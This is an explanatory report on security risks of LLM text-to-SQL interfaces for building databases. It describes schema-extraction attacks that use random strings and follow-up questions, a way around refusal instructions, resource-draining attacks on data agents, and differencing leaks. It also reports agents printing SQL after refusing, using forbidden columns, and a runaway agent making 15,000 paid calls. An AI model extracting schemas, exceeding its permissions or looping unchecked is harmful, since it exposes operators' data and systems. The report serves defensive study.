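*Schema-Aware Localisation (SAL)* (2026) measured how much a model depends on the schema in its prompt, using a live Oracle database. The system scored 2.2% with no schema information and 62.6% with the relevant tables and columns in the prompt. A designer can leave the schema out and have the model look it up, as in *TRUST-SQL* (2026), where an agent explores an unknown database. The agent then needs permission to read the database's description of its tables, so the names still reach the model.

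Once the model has the names, its queries include them in normal use. The query about warm rooms on the third floor, for example, contains the names of two tables and six columns and shows how the tables link. Many tools display the SQL so that users can check it or learn from it, and an attacker can collect it.

### The Klisura and Rios attack

Klisura and Rios (2024), in *Unmasking Database Vulnerabilities*, turned this into a systematic attack. (Rios also worked on the IoT-SQL benchmark.) Their attacker can type questions and read the model's output, but has no access to the database and knows nothing about it. The attack has four steps:

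1. The attacker sends 50 initial inputs. Some are random strings of characters, and others ask about the database's structure, such as which tables contain dates.
2. A second model, GPT-4o-mini, reads the replies and drafts a schema. It also guesses at tables that it would expect to find. If the replies mention students, there may well be a table of courses.
3. The second model writes 30 everyday questions designed to bring out the missing parts, and the attacker puts them to the first model. A question about which courses students take should produce a query that joins the relevant tables.
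4. The second model assembles a final schema from all the replies.

Klisura and Rios scored each reconstruction with F1, which combines two measures. Precision is the share of the attacker's names that are right, and recall is the share of the real names that the attacker found. F1 is their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a database has five tables, and the attacker names six, four of them correctly. Precision is 4/6, recall is 4/5 and F1 is about .73. A perfect reconstruction has an F1 of 1. A column counts as correct only if the attacker also assigns it to the right table.

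The test databases came from two public text-to-SQL benchmarks, Spider (about five tables per database) and BIRD (about seven). The table below gives F1 scores for the full attack with 50 initial inputs, except in the last column, where the attacker used only random strings.

| Attacked model | Spider tables | Spider columns | BIRD tables | BIRD columns | Spider tables, random strings only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
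| GPT-4 | .973 | .857 | .942 | .352 | .652 |
| Code Llama | .994 | .961 | .983 | .497 | .959 |
| Llama 2 | .978 | .877 | .969 | .409 | .893 |
| T5-Large | .746 | .369 | .600 | .144 | .636 |
| GPT-4, told to refuse | .772 | .515 | .680 | .234 | .014 |

The most surprising inputs are random strings, of which Klisura and Rios list fifteen. A model with a schema in its prompt and an instruction to reply only in SQL will tend to write a query even in response to gibberish, and the only table and column names it has are the real ones. Models can leak the schema whether they are good or bad at SQL. Code Llama revealed the most, yet it answered only 44% of ordinary Spider questions correctly, compared with 71% for GPT-4.

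Column names were harder to recover on BIRD, probably because its databases have about 73 columns each in the development set, compared with about 22 in Spider's. Each query mentions only a few columns, so an attacker needs more queries. With 100 initial inputs, the GPT-4 score on BIRD columns rose from .352 to .458, and with 300 it reached .601. The IoT-SQL building database has 173 columns in 12 tables, so an attacker would probably find the tables quickly but take longer to find the columns.

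More inputs weakened the attack on two models in Klisura and Rios's results, which contradicts their conclusion that more inputs generally improve it on every model. For T5-Large, the table score on Spider fell from .746 with 50 inputs to .363 with 300, and SQLCoder shows the same pattern. Both models were trained specifically for text-to-SQL. A likely reason for the decline is that they invent names when the input makes no sense, so more inputs add more invented names. The follow-up questions do not always help either. Against GPT-4 on BIRD columns, a version of the attack that stopped after the first draft scored .393, compared with .352 for the full method.

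It is unclear how much of the score comes from leakage and how much from good guessing. Spider and BIRD are public, so a model may have seen their schemas in training and could complete a familiar one from a few names. To rule this out, Klisura and Rios made 100 new databases, and the attack scored .998 on GPT-4's table names. But they used GPT-4 to make the databases and a closely related model to guess the schemas. They report no run in which the second model guessed from the topic alone, which would have separated leakage from guessing. The names in a real building's database should be harder to guess, because an installer may have abbreviated them.

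The scoring also counts some near misses as complete failures. An attacker who writes "student" for a table named "students" gets no credit, though the target model would easily interpret the request correctly. One attack costs a few cents.

### Telling the model to refuse

The simplest defence is an instruction in the prompt. Klisura and Rios told the models to answer "N/A" to gibberish, to questions unrelated to the database and to any request for schema details, and gave examples. Against random strings, this cut the table score on Spider from .652 to .014 for GPT-4, but the score for Llama 2 was still .502.

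The full attack got around the instruction. GPT-4 with the instruction still scored .772, because some of the attacker's questions are ordinary questions about the data. The model is supposed to answer those, and its answers contain table names. A rule strict enough to block these questions would also block them when a facility manager asks.

With 100 initial inputs instead of 50, the table score against the defended GPT-4 rose to .999. That jump is oddly large, since the column score rose only from .515 to .527. The instruction protected columns better than tables. Even after 300 inputs, the attacker scored .347 on BIRD columns, compared with .601 without the defence. The instruction slows an attacker down, and limiting how many questions each user can ask would slow them further, but neither will stop a patient user from learning the table names.

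### Newer models and role permissions

The GPT-4 version in these tests dates from January 2024, and the open models are older or much smaller than those in use now. Later research has mostly shifted to whether a model given a user's permissions will stay within them. This matters for schema disclosure because a query that exceeds those permissions contains table or column names the user isn't allowed to see. If the interface displays the query, the user learns those names even when the database rejects it.

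Klisura, Khoury and colleagues (2025), in *Role-Conditioned Refusals*, gave each of 233 databases four roles, from full access down to a few harmless tables. The models had to write SQL for permitted questions and refuse the rest. In one design, a single model decided whether to answer and wrote the query. In another, a second model checked the query against the role's permissions. On the BIRD benchmark, GPT-4o-mini's F1 score for refusals was .701 alone and .852 with a checker. After fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of the task, the small model Mistral-7B scored .933 on Spider, where its training examples came from, but only .663 on BIRD.

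Klisura and colleagues report that the rate at which the checking design wrongly let forbidden questions through rose from 5.5% with short lists of permissions to 33% with long ones, which ran to about 23,000 characters. But the same results give a refusal recall of .974 for long policies, which would mean that the models let through fewer than 3% of forbidden questions. The figures would be consistent if the 33% were questions wrongly refused, or if the scores described permits instead of refusals. In either case errors grew with policy length, but it isn't clear whether the models wrongly allowed more questions or wrongly refused more.

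Some smaller models also began a reply with "Access Denied" and then printed the SQL anyway, exposing the parts of the schema that the query used. Explaining a denial can also leak the schema. If a checker reports that a request failed because of the salary column, the user learns that this column exists. SecureMCP's approach is safer because it gives the user a plain denial and records the reason in a log.

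Fei and Yang (2026), in *Benchmarking Text-to-SQL under Role-Based Access Control*, tested larger models on 53 databases and more than 21,000 combinations of question and role. They added LiveSQLBench, a harder benchmark with bigger databases and tasks that include changing data. The table gives the share of all questions for which the model broke the role's rules by using something forbidden or answering when it should have refused.

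| Model | Spider | BIRD | LiveSQLBench |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 2.6% | 10.5% | 17.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.9% | 7.7% | 13.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, reasoning version | 2.1% | 8.8% | 26.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10.9% | 21.2% | 35.3% |
| Snowflake-R1-7B | 48.7% | 65.1% | 82.0% |

Snowflake-R1-7B, a specialist text-to-SQL model, refused almost none of the BIRD questions, although about 65% of them call for a refusal. The best general models did far better, but the questions were ordinary, the prompt stated the permissions, and nobody was trying to trick the models. All of these models date from 2025, and current ones would probably do better still. Even a 1% error rate is high for a permission system, though, because an attacker can keep asking.

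Fine-tuning cut Llama3-SQLCoder-8B's violation rate on Spider from 50% to 6%, but it also made the model wrongly refuse a fifth of all questions. The share of permitted questions that it answered correctly and compliantly fell from about 61% to 45%. Worked examples in the prompt helped some models and harmed others. Fei and Yang conclude that the final decision has to depend on fixed rules outside the model, and David C's advice leads to the same conclusion.

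### What an intruder could learn about a building

Suppose the manager's database also holds records from doors, cameras and alarms. The names below are invented.

| Name in the schema | What an intruder learns from it | What they would still need the data for |
| --- | --- | --- |
| `door_event.badge_id` | Doors open by badge, and the system logs each use | Whose badge opens which door |
| `door.unlock_on_power_loss` | Some doors may open in a power cut | Which ones |
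| `camera.firmware_version` | The database lists each camera's software version | Whether any camera runs a version with a known flaw |
| `camera.retention_days` | The system deletes recordings after a set time | How long that is |
| `alarm_zone.bypassed_until` | Staff can switch off part of the alarm temporarily | Which part is off tonight |

The answers in the right-hand column are much more dangerous than the names, but correctly set permissions protect them. The names help an intruder decide which of those answers to go after, since someone who has never seen the building's software would not think to ask about bypassed alarm zones.

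Names in a schema can also identify the products in use. The network tables in IoT-SQL are logs from Zeek, an open-source network monitoring tool, and Pavlich and colleagues kept each log as its own table. An intruder who recognises Zeek's column names knows which tool monitors the network, and can use Zeek's public documentation to find out what each log records.

Missing names are less reliable evidence. An intruder who finds no table for glass-break sensors might assume the building has none, when the reconstruction just missed the table. Reconstructions can also contain tables that don't exist. In one example from Klisura and Rios, the short version of the attack produced a table of musical genres that wasn't in the database.

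### Should a schema be secret at all?

The argument for secrecy goes like this:

1. An attacker can recover the schema by questioning the model.
2. With the schema, the attacker can do harm that would otherwise be impossible or more difficult.
3. The building's operator can prevent this at a reasonable cost.
4. So the operator should keep the schema secret.

The evidence for the first premise is good where databases are small and users can see the SQL. Klisura and Rios acknowledge that real databases can have hundreds or thousands of tables. They also didn't test an interface that shows only a written answer. Hiding the SQL should make the attack harder, though column headings and error messages may still reveal names.

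Many security engineers would reject the second premise. Under a long-standing rule in the field, known in cryptography as Kerckhoffs's principle, a system should stay secure even if the attacker knows how it works. Only keys and passwords need to be secret, partly because they are easy to change. A schema is hard to change, and former employees, contractors and the software vendor all know it. A vendor may install the same one in hundreds of buildings. Knowing the name of the badge table gets an attacker nothing unless the permissions are wrong, and in that case the permissions are the problem. Some designers treat the schema as safe to share. The method in *Probing Ambiguity* (2026), for example, sends the model a schema and no data, and leaves ordinary database permissions to control what a query can read.

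Permissions are often wrong, and knowing the schema makes the mistakes easier to exploit. Ma and colleagues found connectors whose setup instructions called for far too much access. An attacker who knows the table names can ask for the badge table on the first attempt instead of guessing at twenty names and filling a log with failures. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Data Agents Under Attack*, used schemas this way, fitting each attack they generated to the tables of the data agent it targeted. This shows that the schema is useful to an attacker, but not how much effort it saves.

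The reply seems right, but it supports only modest measures. An operator should fix the permissions first and assume that anyone who can see the model's SQL already knows the table names. It also makes sense to keep sensitive facts out of those names, because permissions on a table's rows can't stop its name from revealing, for example, that a tenant is under investigation.

### Showing each user only part of the schema

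The third premise depends on whether a practical defence exists. Klisura and Rios recommend building a separate prompt for each user, with only the tables and columns that the user may access. The software looks up the user's role before it calls the model. In Kim and Yoo's scheme, a facility manager's prompt would then describe sensor readings, devices, weather and buildings but leave out the network logs, so the manager could not extract the names of the log tables from it.

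This doesn't help with names that the model learned in training. A model fine-tuned on the building's own queries may produce names from them whatever the prompt contains. If an agent explores the database, the operator also has to restrict what the agent's login can look up.

A model may also guess the hidden parts of a schema. *How well do LLMs comprehend and design relational database schemata?* (2026) reports that GPT-4o-mini recovered hidden tables, columns and links more often when the visible names hinted at them. For example, a visible column called `badge_id` suggests a hidden table of badges.

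Fei and Yang used BIRD to measure how a model behaves when it sees only the part of the schema that its user's role can access. GPT-5-mini broke the rules on 12.7% of questions with the full schema and on 26.8% with only the role's part. Most of the increase came from questions the model should have refused. It couldn't see the column it needed, so it wrote a query from the permitted columns and answered a different question. In a building, a manager who asks how many people used the east door might get the number of motion readings near it, with no sign that the figure is wrong.

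That is a failure of accuracy more than of secrecy. Secrecy suffers most from queries that break the rules and return the right answer. In a run of 1,534 questions, the number of these queries fell from 43 to about 30 for GPT-5-mini and from 329 to 54 for the non-reasoning version of DeepSeek V3.2. Users with permitted questions seem to lose little. The reported scores imply that GPT-5-mini wrote a rule-abiding query for about 35% of all questions under either schema, roughly the share that the roles were allowed to ask. Fei and Yang don't report how many of those queries were correct with the smaller schema.

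More worryingly, GPT-5-mini used real but forbidden columns in 144 queries per run when it couldn't see them, compared with 69 when it could. BIRD is public, so the model may have remembered some of the names, and others are easy to guess. A building's own column names should be harder to guess, unless its vendor publishes them. The operator should still use the same list of permissions for the prompt and the database login, so that a correctly guessed name produces an error instead of data.

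## Ordinary-looking requests that exhaust a database

Correct permissions stop a facility manager from reading device addresses, but they don't limit how much work the database does on the tables the manager may read. The database can still be open to an availability attack, which makes a system unusable or unaffordable for the people and functions that depend on it. The attacker doesn't have to steal or change anything. The main tool against a building's database is the resource-heavy query, a valid query that takes so much time, memory or money to run that it disrupts other users or functions.

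Such an attack can do four kinds of harm. It can take up the database's processor time, memory and disk reading. It can use up model tokens, and most providers charge for each token the model reads or writes. If the building rents its database or its model from a cloud company, the attack can raise those bills. It can also delay everything else that uses the same equipment, such as the storing of new readings.

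Model usage and database load can rise separately. One short question may lead to a query that uses a few hundred tokens but keeps a database busy for days. Another may make a data agent run hundreds of small queries, so that the model costs more than the database. *Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (2026) notes that a single request can trigger heavy work in both, and calls attacks meant to run up the bill "economic denial of service". *Securing Educational LLMs* (2025) uses "denial of wallet" for much the same thing.

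### How a valid query becomes expensive

Suppose the manager's building has 2,000 sensors, and each one adds a row to the database every minute. That adds up to 2.88 million rows a day, or about 1.05 billion a year.

A question about yesterday needs 2.88 million of those rows. The database can go straight to them if it has an index on the time column. Without one, it has to do a full scan, reading every row in the table. After a year of readings, a full scan reads 365 times as many rows to get the same answer.

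A full scan can happen even when an index exists. The user may ask about all of history, or the model may leave out the date condition or write it in a form that can't use the index. The earlier query about warm rooms compared each timestamp directly with a start and an end. If it had first converted every timestamp to a date, the answer would be the same, but MySQL usually couldn't use an ordinary index on that column, so the manager would wait longer.

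Joins can be far worse. A join without a condition forms every possible pair of rows, as with the network log joined to itself. Wang and colleagues, in their study of attacks on data agents, report one such query on two tables of 13.8 million rows each:

13,800,000 × 13,800,000 ≈ 1.9 × 10¹⁴ pairs

At an assumed 100 million pairs a second, this would take about 22 days. In the example building, a table of readings grows past 13.8 million rows in less than five days.

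A join with a condition can also produce an enormous result if too many rows share the same value. If an installer gave thousands of sensors the placeholder device number 0, and two tables each held 10,000 rows with that number, joining the tables on device number would produce 100 million pairs from those rows alone. Wang and colleagues warn that a few badly chosen values planted in a shared column can increase the resources a query uses by orders of magnitude. An outsider able to write to that column could plant them, and the resource-heavy query would then come from an innocent user.

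The load a request places on a database is the combined load of all the queries the data agent runs, and the request need not include a stopping point. An agent told to keep refining a search until it has missed nothing may never stop, because each round can loosen a threshold and add another table. Wang and colleagues give a subtler example, in which a user asks for a defect rate to be calculated in both SQL and Python, with matching results. For 37 defects in 1,000 items, Python returns 0.037, but many databases discard the remainder when dividing whole numbers and return 0. An agent that doesn't recognise the cause may keep trying to make the results match.

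Long chains of tool calls are hard to notice because the user can still get a good answer. Tech Times' *AI Agents Can Be Tricked Into Burning Cash* (2026) reports on a study, *Beyond Max Tokens*, in which manipulated chains raised the cost of one request by up to 658 times while the agent still completed its task.

### When the load reaches alarms and new readings

An overloaded database won't by itself turn off the heating, because the control loop doesn't need the database. Nor will it stop an alarm that a controller or fire panel raises from its own sensor. But some alarms come from rules on the server that compare the latest stored values with a limit every minute or so. An overload can disrupt these alarms and the storage of new readings.

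Storing 2,000 readings a minute, or about 33 a second, is normally light work. But these writes share the processor, memory, disk and a limited number of database connections with the model's queries. One heavy query on a large server may barely affect them, since MySQL runs most of an ordinary query on a single processor core. Ten at once could slow everything down, and a query that fills the disk with temporary results could stop new readings from being stored at all.

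If storage stops for half an hour, 60,000 readings can't be stored on time. Some management systems would queue them and store them late, and others would lose them. The problem is worse for alarm rules that run on the server, because the latest value they can find is from before the stoppage, so a freezer that began to warm up ten minutes ago still looks cold.

The most direct protection is to give the model a separate, read-only copy of the data, called a replica. This works if the copy has its own processor, memory and disk, if the connector can log in only to the copy, and if alarm rules and storage use the original. An attacker can still freeze the copy and disable the question-answering system, but the building will keep recording data.

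A copy on the same physical server as the original gives much weaker protection because they share hardware. A read-only login to the original gives no protection against overload, because every query discussed so far only reads data. A copy doesn't reduce the bills, and under load it can fall behind the original, so that a manager who asks about active alarms gets a confident answer from half-hour-old data.

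### A study of six data agents

Wang and colleagues' *Data Agents Under Attack* (June 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on these attacks. Its attackers are outside writers and account holders who cannot change the model, the agent's code or the database software. In the study's terms, their three goals are hijack (making the agent do something unauthorised), mislead (making it give a false answer) and drain (making it waste resources). This section covers only drain attacks.

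The researchers devised 14 attack techniques, four of them meant to drain resources. They had a language model turn each technique into five templates and fit each template to the tables and columns of five databases. This produced 25 payloads (concrete attacks) per technique, or 350 in total, all fixed before testing began. The databases came from a public collection covering fields such as finance and online retail, and the researchers don't mention any sensor data.

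Four of the tested systems are open source: DataInterpreter, DB-GPT, DeepAnalyze and LAMBDA. The other two, Databricks' Genie Code and the conversational agent in Google's BigQuery, are commercial. Five systems received all 350 payloads, while BigQuery's agent received 275 because it supports only SQL. The researchers also ran the full set on DB-GPT with each of three models in place of its usual one, for a total of 3,075 tests.

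To measure waste, they used the resource amplification ratio:

resource amplification ratio = cost of the attacking request / cost of a comparable harmless request on the same system

They calculated the ratio once for tokens and once for running time, and took the larger result. An attack succeeded if that was above 5. Suppose a harmless request takes 40 seconds and 2,000 tokens, and an attack takes 100 seconds and 14,000 tokens. The ratios are 2.5 for time and 7 for tokens, so the attack counts as a success.

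A ratio makes systems of different speeds comparable, but it hides the length of the delay. A request that takes six seconds instead of one passes the threshold, while one that takes three hours instead of one does not. The ratio also depends on which harmless request is used for comparison. An exhaustive investigation should take longer than computing a total, so some of the "successes" near the threshold may be agents doing what they were told. The measure also leaves out financial cost and, more importantly for a building, delay to other functions.

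### What the attacks achieved

The table shows the share of payloads that succeeded for each of the four draining techniques. Each cell covers 25 payloads, so one payload changes the share by four percentage points.

| System | One costly query | Reconciling SQL with Python | Many low-value lines of search | Repetitive search |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DataInterpreter | 4% | 12% | 4% | 0% |
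| DB-GPT | 32% | 20% | 28% | 56% |
| DeepAnalyze | 60% | 12% | 68% | 24% |
| LAMBDA | 36% | 16% | 48% | 52% |
| Databricks Genie Code | 24% | 40% | 76% | 80% |
| BigQuery agent | 12% | Not tested | 16% | 0% |

DataInterpreter's low figures are not evidence that it is secure. It often failed to connect the task to the database, so the attacks had nothing to exhaust.

LAMBDA produced the most dramatic result. Attacks that aimed at one resource-intensive query slowed it down by a factor of 46.2 on average, and eight of them left the agent unresponsive until it reached the study's 30-minute time limit. That average covers only the 9 of 25 attacks that succeeded, apparently including the eight that hung, so it mostly reflects where the researchers set the time limit. A limit of one hour would have nearly doubled it. The share of requests that froze the system, about a third, is a better summary.

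LAMBDA froze because it runs its code in a background process that cannot cancel an individual query. Once the database engine had accepted a huge join, such as the one with 1.9 × 10¹⁴ pairs, the process waited indefinitely for a reply. The engine was SQLite, which runs inside the program that uses it, so the query blocked the agent itself. Wang and colleagues didn't put other users or a stream of incoming readings on the same database. Their result is good evidence that one user can take a question-answering service out of action, but only indirect evidence that the same user could delay an alarm.

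LAMBDA fails more often than the other systems when an attack must increase resource use at least 20-fold to count as a success. It still fails on 32% of the resource-heavy query payloads, while DeepAnalyze's failure rate drops from 60% to 20% and DB-GPT's from 32% to zero. Most of the other successful attacks were requests that used five to twenty times the normal resources. One such request wouldn't bring down a server, but a single user could repeat it all day.

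Of the two commercial services, Databricks had attack success rates of 24% to 80%, and BigQuery had rates of 0% to 16%. Databricks did worse than every open-source system on three of the four techniques, although it was the best of the six systems at refusing unauthorised actions. These results are compatible because a request that exhausts the database breaks no rule, so an agent that follows its rules has no reason to refuse it.

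These commercial figures are less certain than the others. Wang and colleagues define success for these attacks by the ratio, but they state that neither service exposes the token counts and running times needed to calculate it. They don't explain how they judged success without it.

Changing the model helped more than the study's summary suggests. With DB-GPT's usual model, DeepSeek-V3.2, the four draining techniques succeeded 34% of the time on average. The average fell to 11% with both Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2, and to 8% with a preview version of Gemini 3 Flash. Wang and colleagues conclude that a different model shifts the risk without removing it, and the detailed results support this. Repetitive searches never succeeded against GPT-5.2, but low-value searches succeeded slightly more often than against DeepSeek (32% against 28%). Low-value searches never succeeded against Gemini,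 but it still wrote the resource-heavy query in 24% of cases. Newer models would probably lower these rates further, but a model can't reliably determine a table's size before querying it.

### The same load without an attacker

Data agents put a heavy load on databases even when no one intends harm. In *Supporting Our AI Overlords*, Liu, Ponnapalli and colleagues (2025) recorded 44 attempts by OpenAI's o3 model to answer questions that needed data from two separate databases. An attempt took 12.67 SQL queries on average, most of them to explore the databases or try out part of the answer. Hints about where to find the data cut the average to 10.38.

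Much of the database's work is repeated. When Liu and colleagues had a smaller model attempt the same problem 50 times independently, often less than 10 to 20% of the steps in the resulting query plans were distinct. A database could in principle save the result of a shared step and reuse it. But ordinary caches recognise a repeated query by its exact text, as *Supporting Dynamic Agentic Workloads* (2025) notes, and two attempts at the same question rarely produce identical text.

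The extra queries do improve the answers. In Liu and colleagues' tests, success rates rose by 14 to 70% as the models made more attempts, so an operator who limits queries too tightly will get worse answers.

The best cost figures come from *Argo-Bench* (Tomitsuka, Raayatsanati and colleagues, 2026), which tested 14 models on 210 business tasks using 7.5 billion rows of data from a simulated food delivery company. Across 9,869 runs, none of which was an attack, the agents scanned 986 tebibytes (about 1,084 terabytes). At BigQuery's list price, the scans cost $6,160, compared with $14,502 for the models.

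Spending was very uneven. For the model Muse Spark 1.3, the median task cost $0.68 in database charges, but the most expensive run cost $11.36, about 17 times as much. That run scanned roughly twice the volume of the entire database and took more than 90 queries, because each query could scan at most 20 gibibytes. With spending this uneven, an alarm set at five times the usual cost would go off regularly for honest work. The factor of 17 isn't an amplification ratio in Wang and colleagues' sense, because the tasks varied in difficulty.

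Model charges can also be a small part of the total cost. A task for GPT-6 Luna, one of the cheaper models in the test, cost about 6 cents in model charges and 65 cents in database charges, so an operator who tracked only token spending would have missed 92% of the cost.

A building's data is small by these standards. If each row takes 24 bytes, a year of readings from 2,000 sensors comes to about 25 gigabytes, and one full scan would cost roughly 14 cents at the same list price. It would take thousands of scans to produce an alarming bill, so for most buildings delay is probably a more serious risk than cost.

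The incidents documented so far look more like accidents than attacks. Mandiant's *AI risk and resilience* (2026) describes one case, which Pogorelec reported in September 2026 in *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill*. According to Churchill's *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* (2026), a financial services company had set an agent to resolve anomalies in its accounts. The agent met a corrupted empty value, the tool it used to format the record failed, and it repeatedly tried to repair the problem. In less than an hour it made more than 15,000 paid calls, at over $3 each, and disrupted live transactions. This trigger is a concern for buildings, where missing readings are routine.

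Grafana Labs' *A tale of two incident responses* describes AI-generated SQL that contained a join without proper limits. The query used up the database's connections and slowed its processors as traffic grew. The article showcases the company's own troubleshooting assistant, so it is better evidence of the mechanism than of how often this happens. Like the queries in a badly built dashboard, this one was part of a deployed application, and a developer could have tested it beforehand.

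Databases were being overloaded long before language models existed. Slack's *the query strikes again* describes how an ordinary background job that was deleting old records overloaded a group of databases. Engineers could prevent new jobs from starting but couldn't stop the ones already running, which is close to what happened with LAMBDA. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases in which AI agents caused harm with no attacker involved, though Cyera sells protection against such harm. There seems to be no public record of anyone deliberately exhausting a building's database through a language model, but this is only mildly reassuring because doing so takes so little skill.

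### What each limit misses

A database can estimate how much work a query will take before running it. Liu and colleagues propose passing the estimate back to the agent, which could then narrow the query, for instance to one floor instead of the whole building. This should help honest agents, but an attacker can insist on the whole building, so a fixed rule must also block queries above a sensible threshold. Kim and Yoo's limit on estimated rows was such a rule, and it stopped only one query across 2,400 attacks. A limit set far above normal use stops only the most extreme queries. In *What Does Tool Ablation Measure?* (2026), a study of text-to-SQL agents, each query could scan up to 200 gigabytes, but the roughly 10,300 queries averaged 0.8 gigabytes and none reached the limit.

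A limit on the amount of data a query scans can also miss queries that do little reading but a lot of computation. Tomitsuka and colleagues set their limit in this unit, the same one BigQuery uses for billing. A join without a condition can read each table once and spend nearly all its computation on pairing their rows. Two tables of 13.8 million rows each, at 24 bytes a row, hold about 0.7 gigabytes together, far below the 20-gibibyte limit, yet joining them this way would form 1.9 × 10¹⁴ pairs. Estimating the number of pairs would catch this case, but the estimates rely on the database's statistics about its own data, and planted values can make those statistics misleading.

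A time limit works without predictions, because the database stops any query that runs longer than, say, 30 seconds. This would have ended every one of LAMBDA's hung queries, and it is probably the most useful single setting for a building. The database must enforce the limit itself. If only the agent stops waiting, the query may keep running, and a user who tries again starts another one. A time limit doesn't prevent a long series of queries that each take 29 seconds, and on a server that is already overloaded, it also stops legitimate queries that have slowed down.

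Quotas restrict how much each user can consume in an hour or a day. Many services count requests because that is easy, but some requests use far more computation than others. *ThinkTrap* (2025) describes an attack on model services that stays within the permitted rate and uses prompts designed to produce extremely long outputs, so that a few requests do as much damage as many. A quota should therefore count tokens and seconds of database time. It should also track each user separately. If a connector sends everyone's queries through one login, a quota on that login would let one tenant use up the whole building's allowance and block everyone else.

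Step limits stop runaway chains. Even a limit of a few hundred calls would have ended the accounting agent's loop in its first minutes, but useful work also takes many steps. *What Does Tool Ablation Measure?* compared two setups of the same agent with a limit of 20 calls. With Qwen 27B, in each run, one setup failed about 41 tasks that the other solved, and the limit caused about 25 of those failures. With Gemini, it caused none. Tomitsuka and colleagues allowed 500 turns, and only 0.6% of runs reached that limit. An operator would have to set the limit separately for each model. Step limits also can't stop a single enormous query.

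These limits work much better together, because the worst case is their product. If a query can run for 30 seconds, a request can make 20 queries and a user can send 50 requests a day, one account can take up at most 30 × 20 × 50 = 30,000 seconds of database time a day, a little over eight hours. That is still a lot, but limiting each user to one query at a time would keep it from blocking other work. If any one of the three limits is missing, there is no maximum. In *Argo-Bench*, the limits on scanning and turns protected the researchers from a disastrous bill more than from waste, since at one query per turn they would have allowed a run to spend about $61 on the database, roughly 90 times the highest median for any model.

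### Checked plans in Flash-Fusion

These limits all act on a query that the model has already written. *Flash-Fusion* (Patherya, Dhekne and Romero, 2025) instead restricts what the model can write. To answer a question about sensor data, the model writes a plan made up of steps chosen from 24 predefined operations, such as filtering, averaging and comparing groups. It never writes SQL or program code.

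One example comes from a bus fitted with motion sensors. A user asks whether the northern half of the route is rougher than the southern half. The software first checks whether the data can answer the question, and rejects the question if not. The model receives only a profile of the table, with column names, types and summary figures. It links "northern half" to latitude and "rougher" to the variation in acceleration. Its plan splits the readings at the median latitude, averages the variation on each side and compares the averages. Before the plan runs, ordinary code checks that its operations and columns exist, that the columns have suitable types, and that each step uses only results from earlier steps. Tested software then runs the plan on the full table.

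Patherya and colleagues tested this on three collections of sensor data with 60 questions, each worded several ways. Flash-Fusion answered 92.2% correctly in an average of 3.3 seconds. The best alternative, a ReAct agent that writes and runs Python step by step, answered 76.1% correctly in 21.2 seconds. Another language model graded the answers, which adds some uncertainty, but the gap is wide.

The system's main benefit for availability is a side effect of working on one table at a time. None of its nine families of operations joins tables, so a plan can't contain a join without a condition. The length of a valid plan is also known before it runs. JARVIS, which builds its SQL from a model's parameters, has a similar advantage.

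A valid plan can still take too much time or memory to run. None of the checks estimates how many rows a plan will process, so a filter over a billion rows passes just like a filter over a thousand. The current version also loads the whole table into memory for each question. The largest table in the tests had 26 million rows, about nine days of readings in the example building. A full year at 24 bytes a row would need about 25 gigabytes, more than the test laptop's 16. If several users asked questions at once, each question might need its own copy. An operator could avoid this by having a database carry out the operations, with the usual time limits.

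Flash-Fusion's low cost depends on users repeating similar questions. It saves the sequence of steps from each successful plan. When a similar question arrives, a small model only has to fill in the new columns and values. A question costs about $0.0002 with saved plans and $0.0019 without them, which is more than the ReAct agent's $0.0011. The test favored this method because it repeated every question in different words. An attacker who avoided repeating questions could raise the cost per question nearly eightfold, enough to exceed Wang and colleagues' threshold, though each question would still cost only a fifth of a cent.

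The larger gap is the open-ended ReAct agent, which Patherya and colleagues keep as a fallback for questions that the 24 operations can't express. Someone who wants to exhaust the system would try to phrase a request so that it reaches this agent, because there the model writes its own code again and the plan checks no longer apply. An operator who adopts this design for safety should either refuse such questions or run the fallback on a separate copy of the data with strict limits on time and steps.

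## Leaks from permitted questions and false answers from planted data

A time limit stops a query that runs too long, but two quick queries can still reveal private data if someone subtracts one answer from the other. Suppose a building's tenants may see energy totals but not the use of any single office. One tenant asks for yesterday's total for the third floor, which has 12 offices, and gets 61.4 kilowatt-hours. The tenant then asks for the same total without office 6 and gets 56.9, so office 6 used 4.5 kilowatt-hours.

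This is a differencing attack, and it works on any quantity that can be summed, including the number of people present. Averages are also vulnerable, because multiplying an average by the number of offices gives the total. Both queries are within the tenant's permissions, so a filter like SecureMCP, which checks each query separately, has no basis for refusing either. *Agents That Know Too Much*, a 2026 survey of privacy in AI agents, calls leakage that builds up across steps or sessions "compositional leakage" and treats it as a separate category.

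### What a room's readings reveal about a person

*Privacy-Enhanced Architecture for Occupancy-based HVAC Control* (Jia, Dong and colleagues, 2016) explains how headcounts can identify people. If one of two people leaves a meeting room and the count in a private office then goes from zero to one, the office directory can supply the name missing from the counts. An earlier study it cites combined counts with a directory and people's usual movements to recover individuals' locations with more than 90% accuracy.

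Air quality readings can reveal what someone is doing. For *PrivateHub* (2026), Gao, Pan and colleagues put commercial air monitors in two offices and had five people type, make video calls, write on a whiteboard and stand with a drink. A classifier told the four activities apart with 82% to 87% accuracy, compared with about 25% for guessing. The monitors also measured sound levels, which probably helped the classifier identify the calls. Five people are too few to predict the accuracy in another building. Carbon dioxide alone reveals less detail. In the research lab described in *Exploiting Air Quality Monitors to Perform Indoor Surveillance* (2024), the carbon dioxide level began to rise when people arrived at about ten o'clock and fell slightly during meals and breaks. In a private office, the same readings would show when one person arrived and took breaks.

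Permissions often overlook that sensor readings can be personal. None of the columns that Kim and Yoo marked as sensitive holds sensor readings, so their facility manager could ask directly for a single room's motion or carbon dioxide readings, without subtracting one answer from another. Someone has to decide which readings are personal before an operator worries about differencing.

### How often data agents leaked protected records

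Wang and colleagues included two such types of attack in their tests of six data agents. In one, the attacker asks a series of permitted questions and combines the answers. In the other, the attacker states a single goal, and the agent plans the questions and combines the answers itself. Each percentage is based on 25 attacks, as in the study's other results.

| System | Attacker plans the questions | Agent plans the questions |
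| --- | --- | --- |
| Four open-source agents | 8–44% | 20–40% |
| Databricks Genie Code | 0% | 4% |
| BigQuery agent | 12% | 12% |
| DB-GPT with DeepSeek-V3.2 | 44% | 40% |
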